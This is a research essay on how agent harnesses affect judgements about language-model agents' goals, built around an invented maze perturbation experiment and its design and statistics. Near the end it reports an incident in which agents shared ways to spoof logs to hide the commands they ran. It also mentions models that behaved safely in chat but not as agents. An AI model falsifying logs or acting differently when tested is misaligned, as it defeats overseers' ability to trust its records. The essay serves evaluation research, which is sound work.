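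Agents also failed differently depending on the harness, which can matter as much for goal attribution as how often they succeed. When Goose's agents got stuck, they usually stopped without offering a solution. OpenHands-SDK's agents sometimes submitted plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode's more often ran out of time. An observer might describe the same model as quick to give up in Goose and persistent in OpenCode.

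### Comparing the harness with other factors

Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compare. Rodionov describes Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues tested five models with five agent architectures (roughly, types of harness) on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the architecture did, but the architecture still mattered for any given model. Comparing models with a wider range of ability would tend to make the choice of model look more important.

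In games, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, compared the harness with reasoning effort. An agent watches a hidden program play a game, tries it against opponents of the agent's own design, and writes code to reproduce its behaviour. The score is the average distance between the moves of the copy and those of the original, so 0 is perfect. These are GPT-5.5's results on 15 hidden programs per game:

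| Game | mini-SWE-agent, low effort | Codex, low effort | Codex, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Halite | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Poker | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| RoboCode | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| RobotRumble | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

On average, changing the harness reduced the distance by 0.03, and raising the effort reduced it by a further 0.04. Effort mattered much more than the harness in Halite, but the harness mattered more in RobotRumble. In RoboCode, switching to Codex made the copy slightly worse. These differences are uncertain because repeated runs with another model varied a lot in all three games.

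Rahmani and colleagues say the two effects add together, but they didn't test mini-SWE-agent at high effort. Without that fourth combination, we can't tell whether the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3.

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* reports a stronger dependence on the harness in Collab-Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. When the harness gave clear instructions on how to collaborate, larger models did better, whether they played with copies of themselves or with other models. Without those instructions, the models struggled to work out how to collaborate, and the relationship between size and performance no longer held. Someone who saw only the agents without instructions might conclude that they didn't care about the shared task, when they may just not have known how to divide the work.

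### Why long games may show larger effects

The average harness effects on Gringras's short questions are much smaller than the 35.9-point gap between Astra's scores in two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses at maximum effort. The length of the games is a plausible reason. A short question fits into one prompt, but in a game with hundreds of moves, the harness determines how much information from earlier moves stays available to the model.

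Small errors can also compound. Suppose a task requires a series of correct steps, and a better harness raises the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 99.5%. On a one-step task, the improvement is half a percentage point. Over 200 steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 13.4% to 36.7%, a gain of 23 points. Over 2,000 steps, both chances are practically zero, and so is the difference. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which weakens the effect, but a mistake that enters the agent's notes can cause many more.

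None of these studies varied task length while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The closest evidence on memory comes from Rahmani and colleagues, who cleared the conversation after each of five rounds. The agents then closed 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points less of the initial distance to the hidden program, a modest loss, but they could still keep notes between rounds.

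The programming results suggest that task length alone doesn't produce large harness effects, because those tasks took many turns and success rates still changed little between harnesses. A coding agent can reread its files to see what it has done, whereas a game agent can't look at an earlier screen unless the harness has saved it. The harnesses in the programming studies were also all complete coding agents, while game studies often compared a minimal harness with an elaborate one. Some of the larger effects in games may therefore come from larger differences between the harnesses.

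## Whether a goal belongs to the model, the harness or the whole system

When the result of a perturbation test depends on the harness, researchers have to decide what the result is evidence about. In an invented example, an agent plays a maze game, and its prompt includes an instruction to leave by the exit. The exit has always been in the east, and the experimenter moves it to the west. The agent sees a text map of the whole maze in both versions. Without tools, it escapes from 92% of the original mazes and 8% of the altered ones. With the same model weights and a pathfinder in the harness, it escapes from 96% of the original mazes and 91% of the altered ones.

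The 84-point drop suggests that the model heads east, while the 5-point drop suggests that the agent is trying to get out. Researchers could treat the tool-free result as the correct description of the model, apply each result only to the system that produced it, or attribute to the model only the behavior it shows across several harnesses.

### The model in a minimal harness

A harness can help some models more than others, so one way to see what a model itself does is to give every model the same small harness. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on these grounds. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. Every company's models get the same interface, so their scores are comparable. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.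 Under its testing policy, tools stay off unless a model's configuration file enables them. ARC Prize tries to give all test-takers, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy.

ARC Prize measures ability, but a similar argument applies to goals. A harness with a short prompt and few other components has fewer places to introduce a goal, and an experimenter can read whatever the model carries forward in visible notes. In the Provider Adapter, part of the model's memory is private reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. A simple harness also fits Everitt and colleagues' view that goal-directedness is intrinsic to a model.

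In the maze, someone with this minimal-harness view would give most weight to the 8%. They would conclude that the model heads east or, more cautiously, that the results don't show it pursuing the exit. They would attribute the 91% to the model and the pathfinder together, just as ARC Prize interprets results from PRO-LONG, where the model can write and run code.

A small harness isn't necessarily neutral, though. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards reasoning after every move therefore tests these models in conditions unlike their training. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its products use, because these best match how people use the models.

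The Standard harness seems to have affected how GPT-6 Astra worked even when it won. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved in both.

The comparison with human players doesn't clearly favour either harness. People remember their reasoning between moves without writing it down, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test. But ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter, which is one reason ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG separately. It seems reasonable for a fair test to let a model keep its reasoning but not to give it a code interpreter. This is a judgement about what to compare, and scores can't settle it.

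Production settings vary between companies and change over time, so comparing two models in their production harnesses changes the harness along with the model. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses, with labels, because they "answer different evaluation questions". Reporting both works for scores, but two harnesses can support contradictory conclusions about a goal, as they do in the maze.

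### Training inside a harness

Training also makes the model harder to separate from the harness, because advice in a training prompt can have lasting effects on the weights. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a student model by reinforcement learning while a teacher model studied its attempts and added strategies and hints to its prompts. It removed all this advice before testing the student.

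The hints give the student something to learn from. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and if they all succeed or all fail, the reward provides no signal about which attempt was better. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of a mixture of successes and failures is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the student solves a task 1% of the time, a set of eight attempts has a 7.7% chance of including both successes and failures. A hint that raises the success rate to 50% increases that chance to 99.2%.

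In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, students trained with the teacher's advice succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than students trained without it, although neither group had advice during the test. Unsuitable advice can do lasting harm, as students trained with a fixed, published set of skills scored 8.1 points lower than those trained without advice.

Developers may also train new models on records of earlier models working in elaborate harnesses. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the co-evolution of models and harnesses, though it mainly concerns improving the harness for a fixed model.

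A model in a minimal harness may therefore still follow advice from a harness it trained in. That behaviour belongs to the model, because it now comes from the weights. But removing components from the current harness doesn't remove the influence of earlier ones on the model. If the maze model had always trained with a pathfinder, it might never have learned to plan a route. Taking the tool away would then expose a missing ability, which an observer might mistake for a preference for the east.

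### The whole system

Another view is that a claim about a goal should cover only the system researchers tested, because the harness helps produce every move.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give good reasons for this caution. They criticise an assumption that they call scaffold-generalization, which is that a model's answers about hypothetical situations indicate how it will behave inside a harness. They point to four differences:

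- An agent receives a long and often messy stream of information, while a questionnaire describes the situation in a few sentences.
- An agent builds up complex actions from simple ones, and most questionnaires offer a short list of options.
- An agent gets feedback over many steps and can adapt to it.
- The harness's prompts and memory change how the model reasons.

In some studies, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Training the model inside a harness might not solve the problem either, because people can run the model in many other harnesses that its developer doesn't control.

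Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary. Much of it compares a chat with an agent, which is a bigger change than adding a pathfinder to a maze game. Some harnesses in Gringras's safety benchmarks also barely changed the average result. A goal may often carry over to a new harness, but researchers shouldn't assume that it does.

On the system view, the maze agent with the pathfinder pursues the exit, the agent without it doesn't, and there is nothing more to conclude about the model. This conclusion is safe but not very useful to anyone who wants to change the harness, because adding one line to the prompt creates a new system, and the old test strictly implies nothing about it.

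Someone who holds the system view could reply that similar harnesses should produce similar behaviour. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model carries some tendency from one harness to the next. Researchers would then need to identify that tendency, which people who hold the system view were trying to avoid.

### A disposition across harnesses

On the disposition view, a goal belongs to the model only if it persists across a stated range of harnesses. Many ordinary properties are also defined over a limited range of conditions. We call salt soluble because it dissolves in water under normal conditions, even though it doesn't dissolve in oil.

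In the maze, the model's success at reaching the exit doesn't persist across the two harnesses, but its choice of the exit as a destination might. The model may decide to go west in both and get lost without a pathfinder, or it may aim for the east whenever it has to find its own way. The escape rates fit both explanations, so someone who takes the disposition view wouldn't yet attribute either goal to the model.

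The range of harnesses is hard to justify. If it contains only one harness, this view is the same as the system view. If it contains every possible harness, no goal will persist, because some harnesses would hide the exit or block every move. An experimenter could also wait for the results and then exclude every harness in which the agent fails as too difficult, in which case no result could count against the claim that the model pursues the exit.

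To avoid this, the experimenter needs reasons for the range of harnesses that don't depend on the result. If developers will only use the model with a pathfinder, harnesses without one may not matter. The experimenter could also test ability separately, for example by asking the agent to go to a specific square in the west and checking whether it can get there without the pathfinder.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest another check using model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known tendency. If a safety assessment reliably detects the tendency across different harnesses and situations, it has at least some validity. For the maze, researchers could train one copy of the model to go east and another to find the exit. If both copies got the same scores in some harness, that harness couldn't distinguish the two goals, and the researchers could exclude it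 before testing the original model.

### How much behaviour can reveal

Even with a well-justified range, researchers may want to predict what the agent will do in a harness they haven't tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematical limits on predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments. They don't discuss harnesses, but a new harness changes what an agent observes and what its actions do, so similar limits should apply.

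Their main results assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will produce the best outcome on average. They also assume that the causal model's predictions are correct in the environment where observers have watched the agent. The observers know how each choice turned out there but can't see the agent's causal model.

Suppose an agent must choose between a northern and a southern route before it can see whether a drawbridge is open. The bridge was open in half of the past games, and in those games the northern route won 90% of the time and the southern route 10%. The experimenter now fixes the bridge open and tells the agent. We might expect the agent to go north.

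But something hidden, such as the weather, may have influenced both the bridge and the routes. Nobody has seen what would have happened if the bridge had been open in the other half of the games. The agent might believe that the northern route would always have lost and the southern route would always have won. The smallest advantage that it could expect from going north is therefore

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.1

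This is negative, so the observers can't rule out that the agent will go south. If the bridge had been open in 80% of past games, the minimum would be 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44, and they could rule it out.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits tighten if the agent's model is also accurate in other environments the observers have seen. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. This favours limiting claims to a stated range of harnesses, because some predictions are possible when the change is known, but a claim about every possible harness has no such support.

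Goal attribution is harder than this, because the main results of Bellot and colleagues assume that observers can measure what the agent is trying to maximise. The paper also considers an agent that pursues a proxy, which only tends to accompany the measured outcome. Unless observers assume some relationship between the proxy and that outcome, they can't infer anything about the agent's choices in a new environment.

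These worst-case limits cover every causal model that fits the observations, including very contrived ones. They show what observers can't prove from behaviour, but one explanation may still be much more plausible than the others.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) studies this problem using over 1.5 million behaviour sequences from language-model agents with 36 different profiles. Inferring the profiles from behaviour worked 12.2 times better than random guessing, but prosocial behaviour often masked differences in the agents' values. The paper concludes that monitoring actions can't replace methods that examine an agent's reasoning directly.

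### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard question whether an agent has a definite goal, and several of their arguments apply to harnesses. They imagine a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it behaves just like a stone that craves nothing. Similarly, if the maze agent can't navigate at all without a pathfinder, we can't infer its goal from its failure.

They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse can be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. Similarly, the maze model might look for the letter X on the map, which marks the exit only because of the rules of the game. A search of the model's internals might find a representation of X but none of escape.

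Goals are harder to infer when two agents respond to each other, because working out each agent's goal requires modeling what it expects the other to do. This calculation quickly becomes intractable. The problem could affect harnesses in which one model delegates navigation to another.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside models will solve these problems, because very different internal processes can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because they are far more complex and because classifiers might do better with activations than with raw weights.

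They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a modelling framework fits a system, and that goals need not be intrinsic to agents. But they accept that such measures can be useful in appropriate settings if researchers are open about their assumptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use a compatible definition, under which a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps predict its behaviour. Researchers can then test whether "it heads east" or "it heads for the exit" better predicts what an agent does, without first deciding whether the goal belongs to the model, the harness or the whole system.

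### Further tests of the maze agent

Two more observations would help to interpret the maze results. The experimenter could record what the model requests from the pathfinder. They could also run the tool-free agent in very easy mazes, with one straight corridor to the new exit in the west and another to the exit's old location in the east. The views would interpret the possible results as follows:

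| Without the pathfinder, in easy mazes | With the pathfinder | Minimal-harness view | System view | Disposition view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes west | Requests the new exit's coordinates | The model pursues the exit | Both systems pursue the exit | The model pursues the exit in both harnesses |
| Goes east | Requests the new exit's coordinates | The model heads east unless a tool changes its target | The two systems have different goals | Neither goal persists |
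| Goes east | Requests "nearest exit" | The model heads east, and the tool finds the exit | The two systems have different goals | Unclear, because the request doesn't show which location the model would choose |

In the first row, the agent pursues the exit under every view, and the original 8% was a capability failure. Arghal and colleagues' map reconstruction could show whether the agent failed because the model's internal map still had the exit in the east.

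The choice of view matters most in the second row. A third harness, with no pathfinder but with a list of every object's coordinates, would help to separate the views. The minimal-harness view predicts that the agent will still go east in the easy mazes, because the model does so when no tool changes its target. The system view makes no prediction, and the disposition view makes none until researchers know which feature of the harness changes the model's target.

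To look for that feature, researchers could leave the pathfinder's description in the prompt but make the tool return an error. If the agent then walks west down the open corridor, the description alone was enough to change its target. If it goes east, the change probably depends on a working tool. In both cases, researchers could attribute a conditional disposition to the model and check it in other harnesses with the same feature. This makes the disposition view the most useful of the three for prediction, but since only two harnesses were tested, the evidence may support only the system view's narrower claim.

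## How to design a perturbation test that controls for the harness

To find out whether an apparent goal depends on the harness, an experimenter has to vary both the harness and the game in the same experiment. The small maze below is an invented example of how this could work, but most of the precautions come from published studies.

### The maze

The maze is a text grid with a hall in the middle and two locked rooms, one to the east and one to the west, that mirror each other. A key lies in the hall, equally far from both doors, and breaks after opening one. An X in one of the rooms marks the exit. The agent's instructions are to leave through the exit. It sees the whole map on every turn, so it doesn't have to explore.

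Each run consists of a practice game and a test game on the same map. In the practice game, the exit is in the "old room." In the test game, it either stays there (the original version) or moves to the "new room" on the other side (the perturbed version). Practice may help or hurt the agent, but it comes before both versions.

The old room is in the east on half the maps and in the west on the other half. Otherwise, an agent that was simply better at moving east might seem to prefer the old room.

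Because the key breaks, the agent has to commit to one door. The door it opens is evidence of where it was heading, even if it gets lost afterwards. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls for task validity, which means that an agent succeeds at a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Escaping the maze isn't a valid test of goals by this standard, because an agent that chose doors at random would escape half the time. The experimenter should therefore record which door the agent opens as well as whether it escapes.

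Fixing the scoring rule in advance is also important. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The maze game can record which door opened, so nobody has to interpret the agent's words.

### Choosing the harnesses

Models A and B both play in three harnesses:

- The minimal harness has a short prompt, the current map, four possible moves and a transcript of earlier moves and visible replies, including those from the practice game.
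- The provider-recommended harness uses the same prompt and map, with the memory settings that the model's developer recommends, such as retained reasoning and compaction.
- The map-and-memory harness is the minimal one plus two tools. One is a table of saved positions, which the model can edit and which appears in every prompt. The other is a route-finder that accepts only coordinates.

Published guidance conflicts on which kind of harness to use. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one shared harness, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It avoids commercial harnesses because they have different tools and retry policies and change between releases. *Harness-Bench* (2026) instead keeps each harness's normal behaviour and fixes only the external task conditions and scoring. It found that no harness was best for all ten of its models.

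*When Agents Fail* (2026) gives four harnesses the same tool permissions, resource budgets and termination conditions, but keeps each harness's own prompts, context management and recovery procedures.

The purpose of the test settles part of this disagreement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. However, it excludes evaluations of agents and of propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and a perturbation test of an agent's goal is both kinds of evaluation.

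Neither a shared minimal harness nor each provider's own harness is enough alone to attribute goals to a model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts comparisons in a single disclosed harness, but also recommends a factorial design, in which every model plays in every harness. The design needs at least two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, task order, execution environment and stopping rules. The maze experiment adds the perturbation to this design.

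Their experiment shows why such a grid needs a lot of data. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, with two runs per task. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. But two of those reversals depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 by 59.0% to 58.5% in one harness, a lead of one success in 200 runs. The variance ratio also depends on the choice of harnesses, which ranged by design from one without retries or verification to one with both.

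### Predictions for every cell

Before collecting any data, the experimenter writes down several hypotheses about what an agent might be doing:

- It seeks the exit, wherever that is.
- It seeks the old room.
- It wants to use the key and doesn't care which door it opens.
- It seeks the exit but trusts the saved positions over the current map.

The last hypothesis involves the same goal as seeking the exit, with a false belief about where the exit is. These are the predictions for the test game, assuming that the agent is able to reach both rooms:

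| Harness | Exit | Seeks the exit | Seeks the old room | Opens any door | Trusts saved positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Unmoved | Old room, escapes | Old room, escapes | Either room, escapes half the time | Old room, escapes |
| Minimal | Moved | New room, escapes | Old room, fails | Either room, escapes half the time | New room, escapes |
| Provider-recommended | Unmoved | Old room, escapes | Old room, escapes | Either room, escapes half the time | Old room, escapes |
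| Provider-recommended | Moved | New room, escapes | Old room, fails | Either room, escapes half the time | New room, escapes |
| Map and memory | Unmoved | Old room, escapes | Old room, escapes | Either room, escapes half the time | Old room, escapes |
| Map and memory | Moved | New room, escapes | Old room, fails | Either room, escapes half the time | Old room, fails |

The six rows apply to each model separately, which gives 12 cells, and models A and B may fit different columns. An agent that opens any door and an agent that seeks the exit both have a perturbation drop of zero, but the first escapes only half the time and opens both doors equally often.

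A summary in the provider-recommended harness could also preserve the exit's old location. If the experimenter considers this likely, they should add it as another hypothesis with its own column before seeing the results. Afterward, it would be too easy to blame a bad summary for any unexpected choice.

A preference for the old room could only come from the agent's context, because neither model has trained on these mazes. To test for a goal in the weights, the experimenter could fine-tune copies of an open model on mazes where the exit is always in the east, then skip the practice game and move the exit to the west.

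### What the tools do alone

Some tools could solve the maze almost without the model, so experimenters should also run scripted players in every harness. A script that fetches the key and picks between the two doors at random should escape about half the time in both versions. A script that always takes the key to the old room should escape every time when the exit stays put and never when it moves. If the scripts don't get these results, the game or the harness has a fault.

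Scripts can also reveal when a tool finds the exit by itself. If the route-finder accepted "nearest exit" as a destination, a script with the key could escape every time without looking at the map.

### Whether the agent noticed the change

The agent may go to the old room because it hasn't noticed that the X marking the exit has moved. To check this, the experimenter can copy the conversation at the start of the test game and ask the copy for the exit's coordinates, since asking in the real run could remind the agent of its goal. The experimenter should also compare the prompts, because a fault in the harness might have left the old map in place.

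A correct answer shows that the model can read the new location from its context, but it doesn't prove that the model used the location when it chose a door. The experimenter should report runs with wrong answers separately but keep them in the main results, because excluding them could remove more runs from one harness than another.

### A change that leaves the goal alone

Even a change unrelated to the goal might confuse the agent, so the experiment needs a third version of the test game, in which the maze is upside down but the exit stays in the old room. Like the reflected grids that Arghal and colleagues used, the flipped maze is as hard as the original.

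Subtracting the drop on flipped maps from the drop with a moved exit gives the part of the drop specific to moving the exit:

(S_original − S_moved) − (S_original − S_flipped) = S_flipped − S_moved

The original score cancels, so this is the escape rate on flipped maps minus the escape rate with the exit moved. One weakness is that flipping the map makes most of the saved positions wrong, while moving the exit makes only one wrong. In the map-and-memory harness, the flip could therefore disrupt the agent more and hide an effect of moving the exit. The door choices should still show whether the agent went to the old room.

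### Ability in each harness

An agent that has the goal of reaching the new room may be unable to get there. The experimenter can measure this ability with a subtask in which the agent has to take the key to a named door and then walk to a marked square inside. The subtask has to use the same harness as the main task, as in the block-tower experiments by Everitt and colleagues.

Suppose that A reaches the marked square in the new room 55% of the time in the minimal harness and 98% of the time in the map-and-memory harness. When we move the exit, A escapes 50% of the time in both. If A chose doors at random, we'd expect it to escape about 27% of the time in the minimal harness and 49% in the map-and-memory harness. The 50% escape rate is therefore good evidence that A seeks the exit in the minimal harness, but no evidence that it does so in the map-and-memory harness.

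### Budgets and retries

The budgets should be the same in every cell. For example, the harness could give the model three tries at a legal move and end the run if all three fail. It should never substitute its own move. The step limit could be three times the length of the shortest route, with each square counting as a step even if the route-finder covers several squares in one call.

Sources broadly agree on fixing budgets. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, sets consistent step limits and timeouts for each item within each harness. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an account of draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a weighted budget of 500,000 tokens for an agent's input and output.

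The same budget can still affect harnesses differently. A harness that resends a long history uses more tokens per move, so its runs may end sooner. The experimenter should report how many runs reached each limit and repeat some of those runs with the limit doubled. If doubling the limit greatly reduces the drop, the limit was causing part of it.

### Removing one component at a time

The map-and-memory harness adds a table of saved positions and a route-finder to the minimal one. If the two harnesses give different results, the experimenter can test the tools separately:

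| Saved positions | Route-finder | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Minimal |
| Yes | No | Table only |
| No | Yes | Route-finder only |
| Yes | Yes | Map and memory |

All four combinations are necessary because one tool's effect may depend on whether the other is present. For example, a false saved position might do little harm to an agent that walks one square at a time and keeps looking at the map, but a lot of harm to an agent that copies the position straight into the route-finder.

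Everything outside the component being varied should stay the same. Otherwise, the experimenter could accidentally change the game while changing the harness. When Rodionov compared two prompts that differed in one instruction, he held the environment's description, actions, observations and termination rules fixed.

The experimenter should also run the test game without the practice game or anything saved from it, so that the agent can't know which room was the old one. If the agent still seems to prefer the old room, probably either the maps have a fault or information has leaked from the practice game.

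### A held-out harness

If the experimenter improves prompts after watching agents play, the final harnesses may fit those mazes and models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends separating the test items into three sets: a few (two to five, for instance) for initial exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final evaluation. Since a program can generate as many mazes as necessary, the experimenter could tune on 40 and evaluate on 400 new ones.

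Tuning can also fit the conclusion to the chosen harnesses, so it makes sense to hold out a harness too. Another team could build one that lists the coordinates of every object instead of drawing a map. The experimenter would register predictions for this harness before running it once, without further changes. Success would make a wider claim more plausible, but one harness is not enough to establish it.

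### How many runs

Each run ends in an escape or a failure. If the success rate is p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. At that rate, the variance of an average over n independent runs is 0.25/n.

The difference between A's and B's drops in one harness combines four averages, one for each model on each version. Their variances add to 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n, so the standard error of the difference is 1/√n. The interaction I is the change in this difference between two harnesses. It combines eight averages, so its standard error is √(2/n).

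These are the results in percentage points:

| Runs per cell | Standard error of the difference between two drops | 95% margin for that difference | 95% margin for I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | ±62 | ±88 |
| 100 | 10 | ±20 | ±28 |
| 400 | 5 | ±10 | ±14 |

Ten games per condition, as in AgenticSTS, would detect only very large differences. Suppose A's drop is 30 points and B's is 12. With 100 runs per cell, the interval for the 18-point difference is about −2 to 38, which includes zero. With 400 runs per cell, it is about 8 to 28.

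The experimenter needs about 7.85/δ² runs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two drops at the 5% significance level. That is about 196 runs per cell for a difference of 20 percentage points and 785 for 10. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many.

Testing one agent's door choice takes far less data than showing that a difference between models doesn't depend on the harness. With 100 runs, the standard error of a rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, so an agent that chooses the new room 90% of the time is easy to tell apart from one that chooses at random.

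Two models, three harnesses and three versions of the test game (original, moved and flipped) make 18 cells. At 400 runs per cell, the main experiment needs 7,200 runs, and the other controls need additional runs. *When Agents Fail* scheduled 35,472 attempts across 72 configurations, or about 493 per configuration, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

### Why one map isn't enough

The calculation assumes independent runs, but runs on the same map share its features, which might include an awkward corridor next to the new room. Playing that map 400 times would give a precise estimate of how the agent does on it but reveal little about other maps.

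If there are k maps with m runs on each, and results on the same map have a correlation of ρ, the data are worth about

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With 400 runs and a correlation of 0.3, the choice of maps makes a huge difference:

| Maps | Runs per map | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 80 | 5 | 182 |
| 40 | 10 | 108 |
| 10 | 40 | 31 |
| 1 | 400 | 3 |

Using the same maps in every cell helps, because a map that is hard in both versions lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the drop. It doesn't remove variation in the drop itself, since moving the exit may matter more on some maps than others. A mixed model can estimate both kinds of variation. For run i on map j, it could take the form

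log-odds of escape = effects of model, harness, version and their interactions + u_j + v_j · moved_i

Here u_j is the general difficulty of map j, v_j is the extra effect of moving the exit on that map, and moved_i is 1 if the exit has moved and 0 otherwise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The accompanying report applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, this quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

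Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times and gives five runs as its own practice. Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same maps every time or unpredictably on different ones, which using a new map for every run can't show. The maze experiment could do both by using 400 maps once in every cell, then repeating 40 of them four more times.

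### From results to claims

The table lists what an experimenter could claim from different patterns of results:

| Result when the exit moves | Result of the controls | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the new room in all three harnesses | The scripts behave as expected, and the held-out harness gives the same result | The model pursues the marked exit in mazes like these, across the tested harnesses |
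| The agent chooses the new room only with the map tools, and rarely opens a door otherwise | Without the tools, it can't reach the new room when asked | The system with the tools pursues the exit; its goal without them is unknown |
| The agent chooses the old room only with the map tools | It chooses the new room when the saved positions are removed | The model pursues the exit, but old information misdirects it |
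| The agent chooses the old room in every harness | It gives the exit's new coordinates correctly and can get there when asked | The model tends to return to a goal's earlier location, despite its instructions |
| The agent chooses both rooms equally often | It can reach both rooms when asked | There is no evidence that it pursues the exit; it may be choosing at random or preferring one compass direction |
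| The agent escapes much less often, but still chooses the new room | Its escape rate falls as much on flipped maps | Changes in the layout disrupt the agent; the lower escape rate isn't evidence of another goal |
| A's drop is larger than B's in every harness | The intervals for both the differences and the interactions are narrow, and the interactions are negligible | A's success depends more on the exit's location than B's does, across the tested harnesses |
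| A's drop is larger in one harness and B's is larger in another | The interval for I excludes zero | Any ranking of the models by drop applies only to a named harness |
| Neither model's escape rate changes much | Both rarely escape even from the original maze | The drop provides no evidence about goals, and the maze needs to be easier |

To claim that an interaction is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. The experimenter can also check the compass direction of every door choice. The old room is in the east on half the maps, so an agent that always goes east will choose it half the time, the same average as random choice.

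### What to report

Published guidance largely agrees that researchers should disclose the harness, but current papers often don't disclose enough about it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers often couldn't tell why.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record with eight components, including memory, tools, permissions and the rules for retries and timeouts. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "harness card" with seven layers. The main difference is that Gertler and colleagues also want a record of changes during a run. In the maze, the agent can edit its saved positions, so a description written before the run could soon be out of date.

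A report on the maze experiment should include:

- the exact model versions, the providers that served them, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the full prompts, the observation format, the tools and their descriptions, and the rules for memory, parsing and retries
- the configuration at the start of each run, every important change with its time and cause, and the configuration at the end
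- the step, token and retry limits, and the number of runs that reached each one
- the maps, the program that generated them, and which maps served for tuning
- the hypotheses, predictions and scoring rules, with the date of registration
- the number of runs, escapes and choices of each door in every cell, including the controls
- the harnesses and prompts that the experimenter tried and discarded, with reasons
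- complete transcripts and the cost of the runs

Counts are especially important when samples are small. Gertler and colleagues mention a sixfold difference between two harnesses on one benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one and 12% in the other. With 50 tasks, those scores are one success and six, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

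The agent shouldn't be able to alter these records. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident. The investigation found that agents had shared ways to make a log show different commands from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some small-scale spoofing. The maze program should therefore record moves and doors itself, in a file the agent can't reach. NIST also recommends closing loopholes in tasks and checking transcripts for cheating. Otherwise, an agent with code tools might open the door by editing the game's files, and choosing a door would no longer use up its key.

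Gertler and colleagues based their components mainly on coding agents, and they regard applying these components to other fields as a hypothesis. For games, the observation format deserves its own entry rather than falling under context or memory. The PokéAgent Challenge treats observation format as one of its five dimensions, and changing from a picture to a table of coordinates could determine whether the agent detects that the exit has moved.
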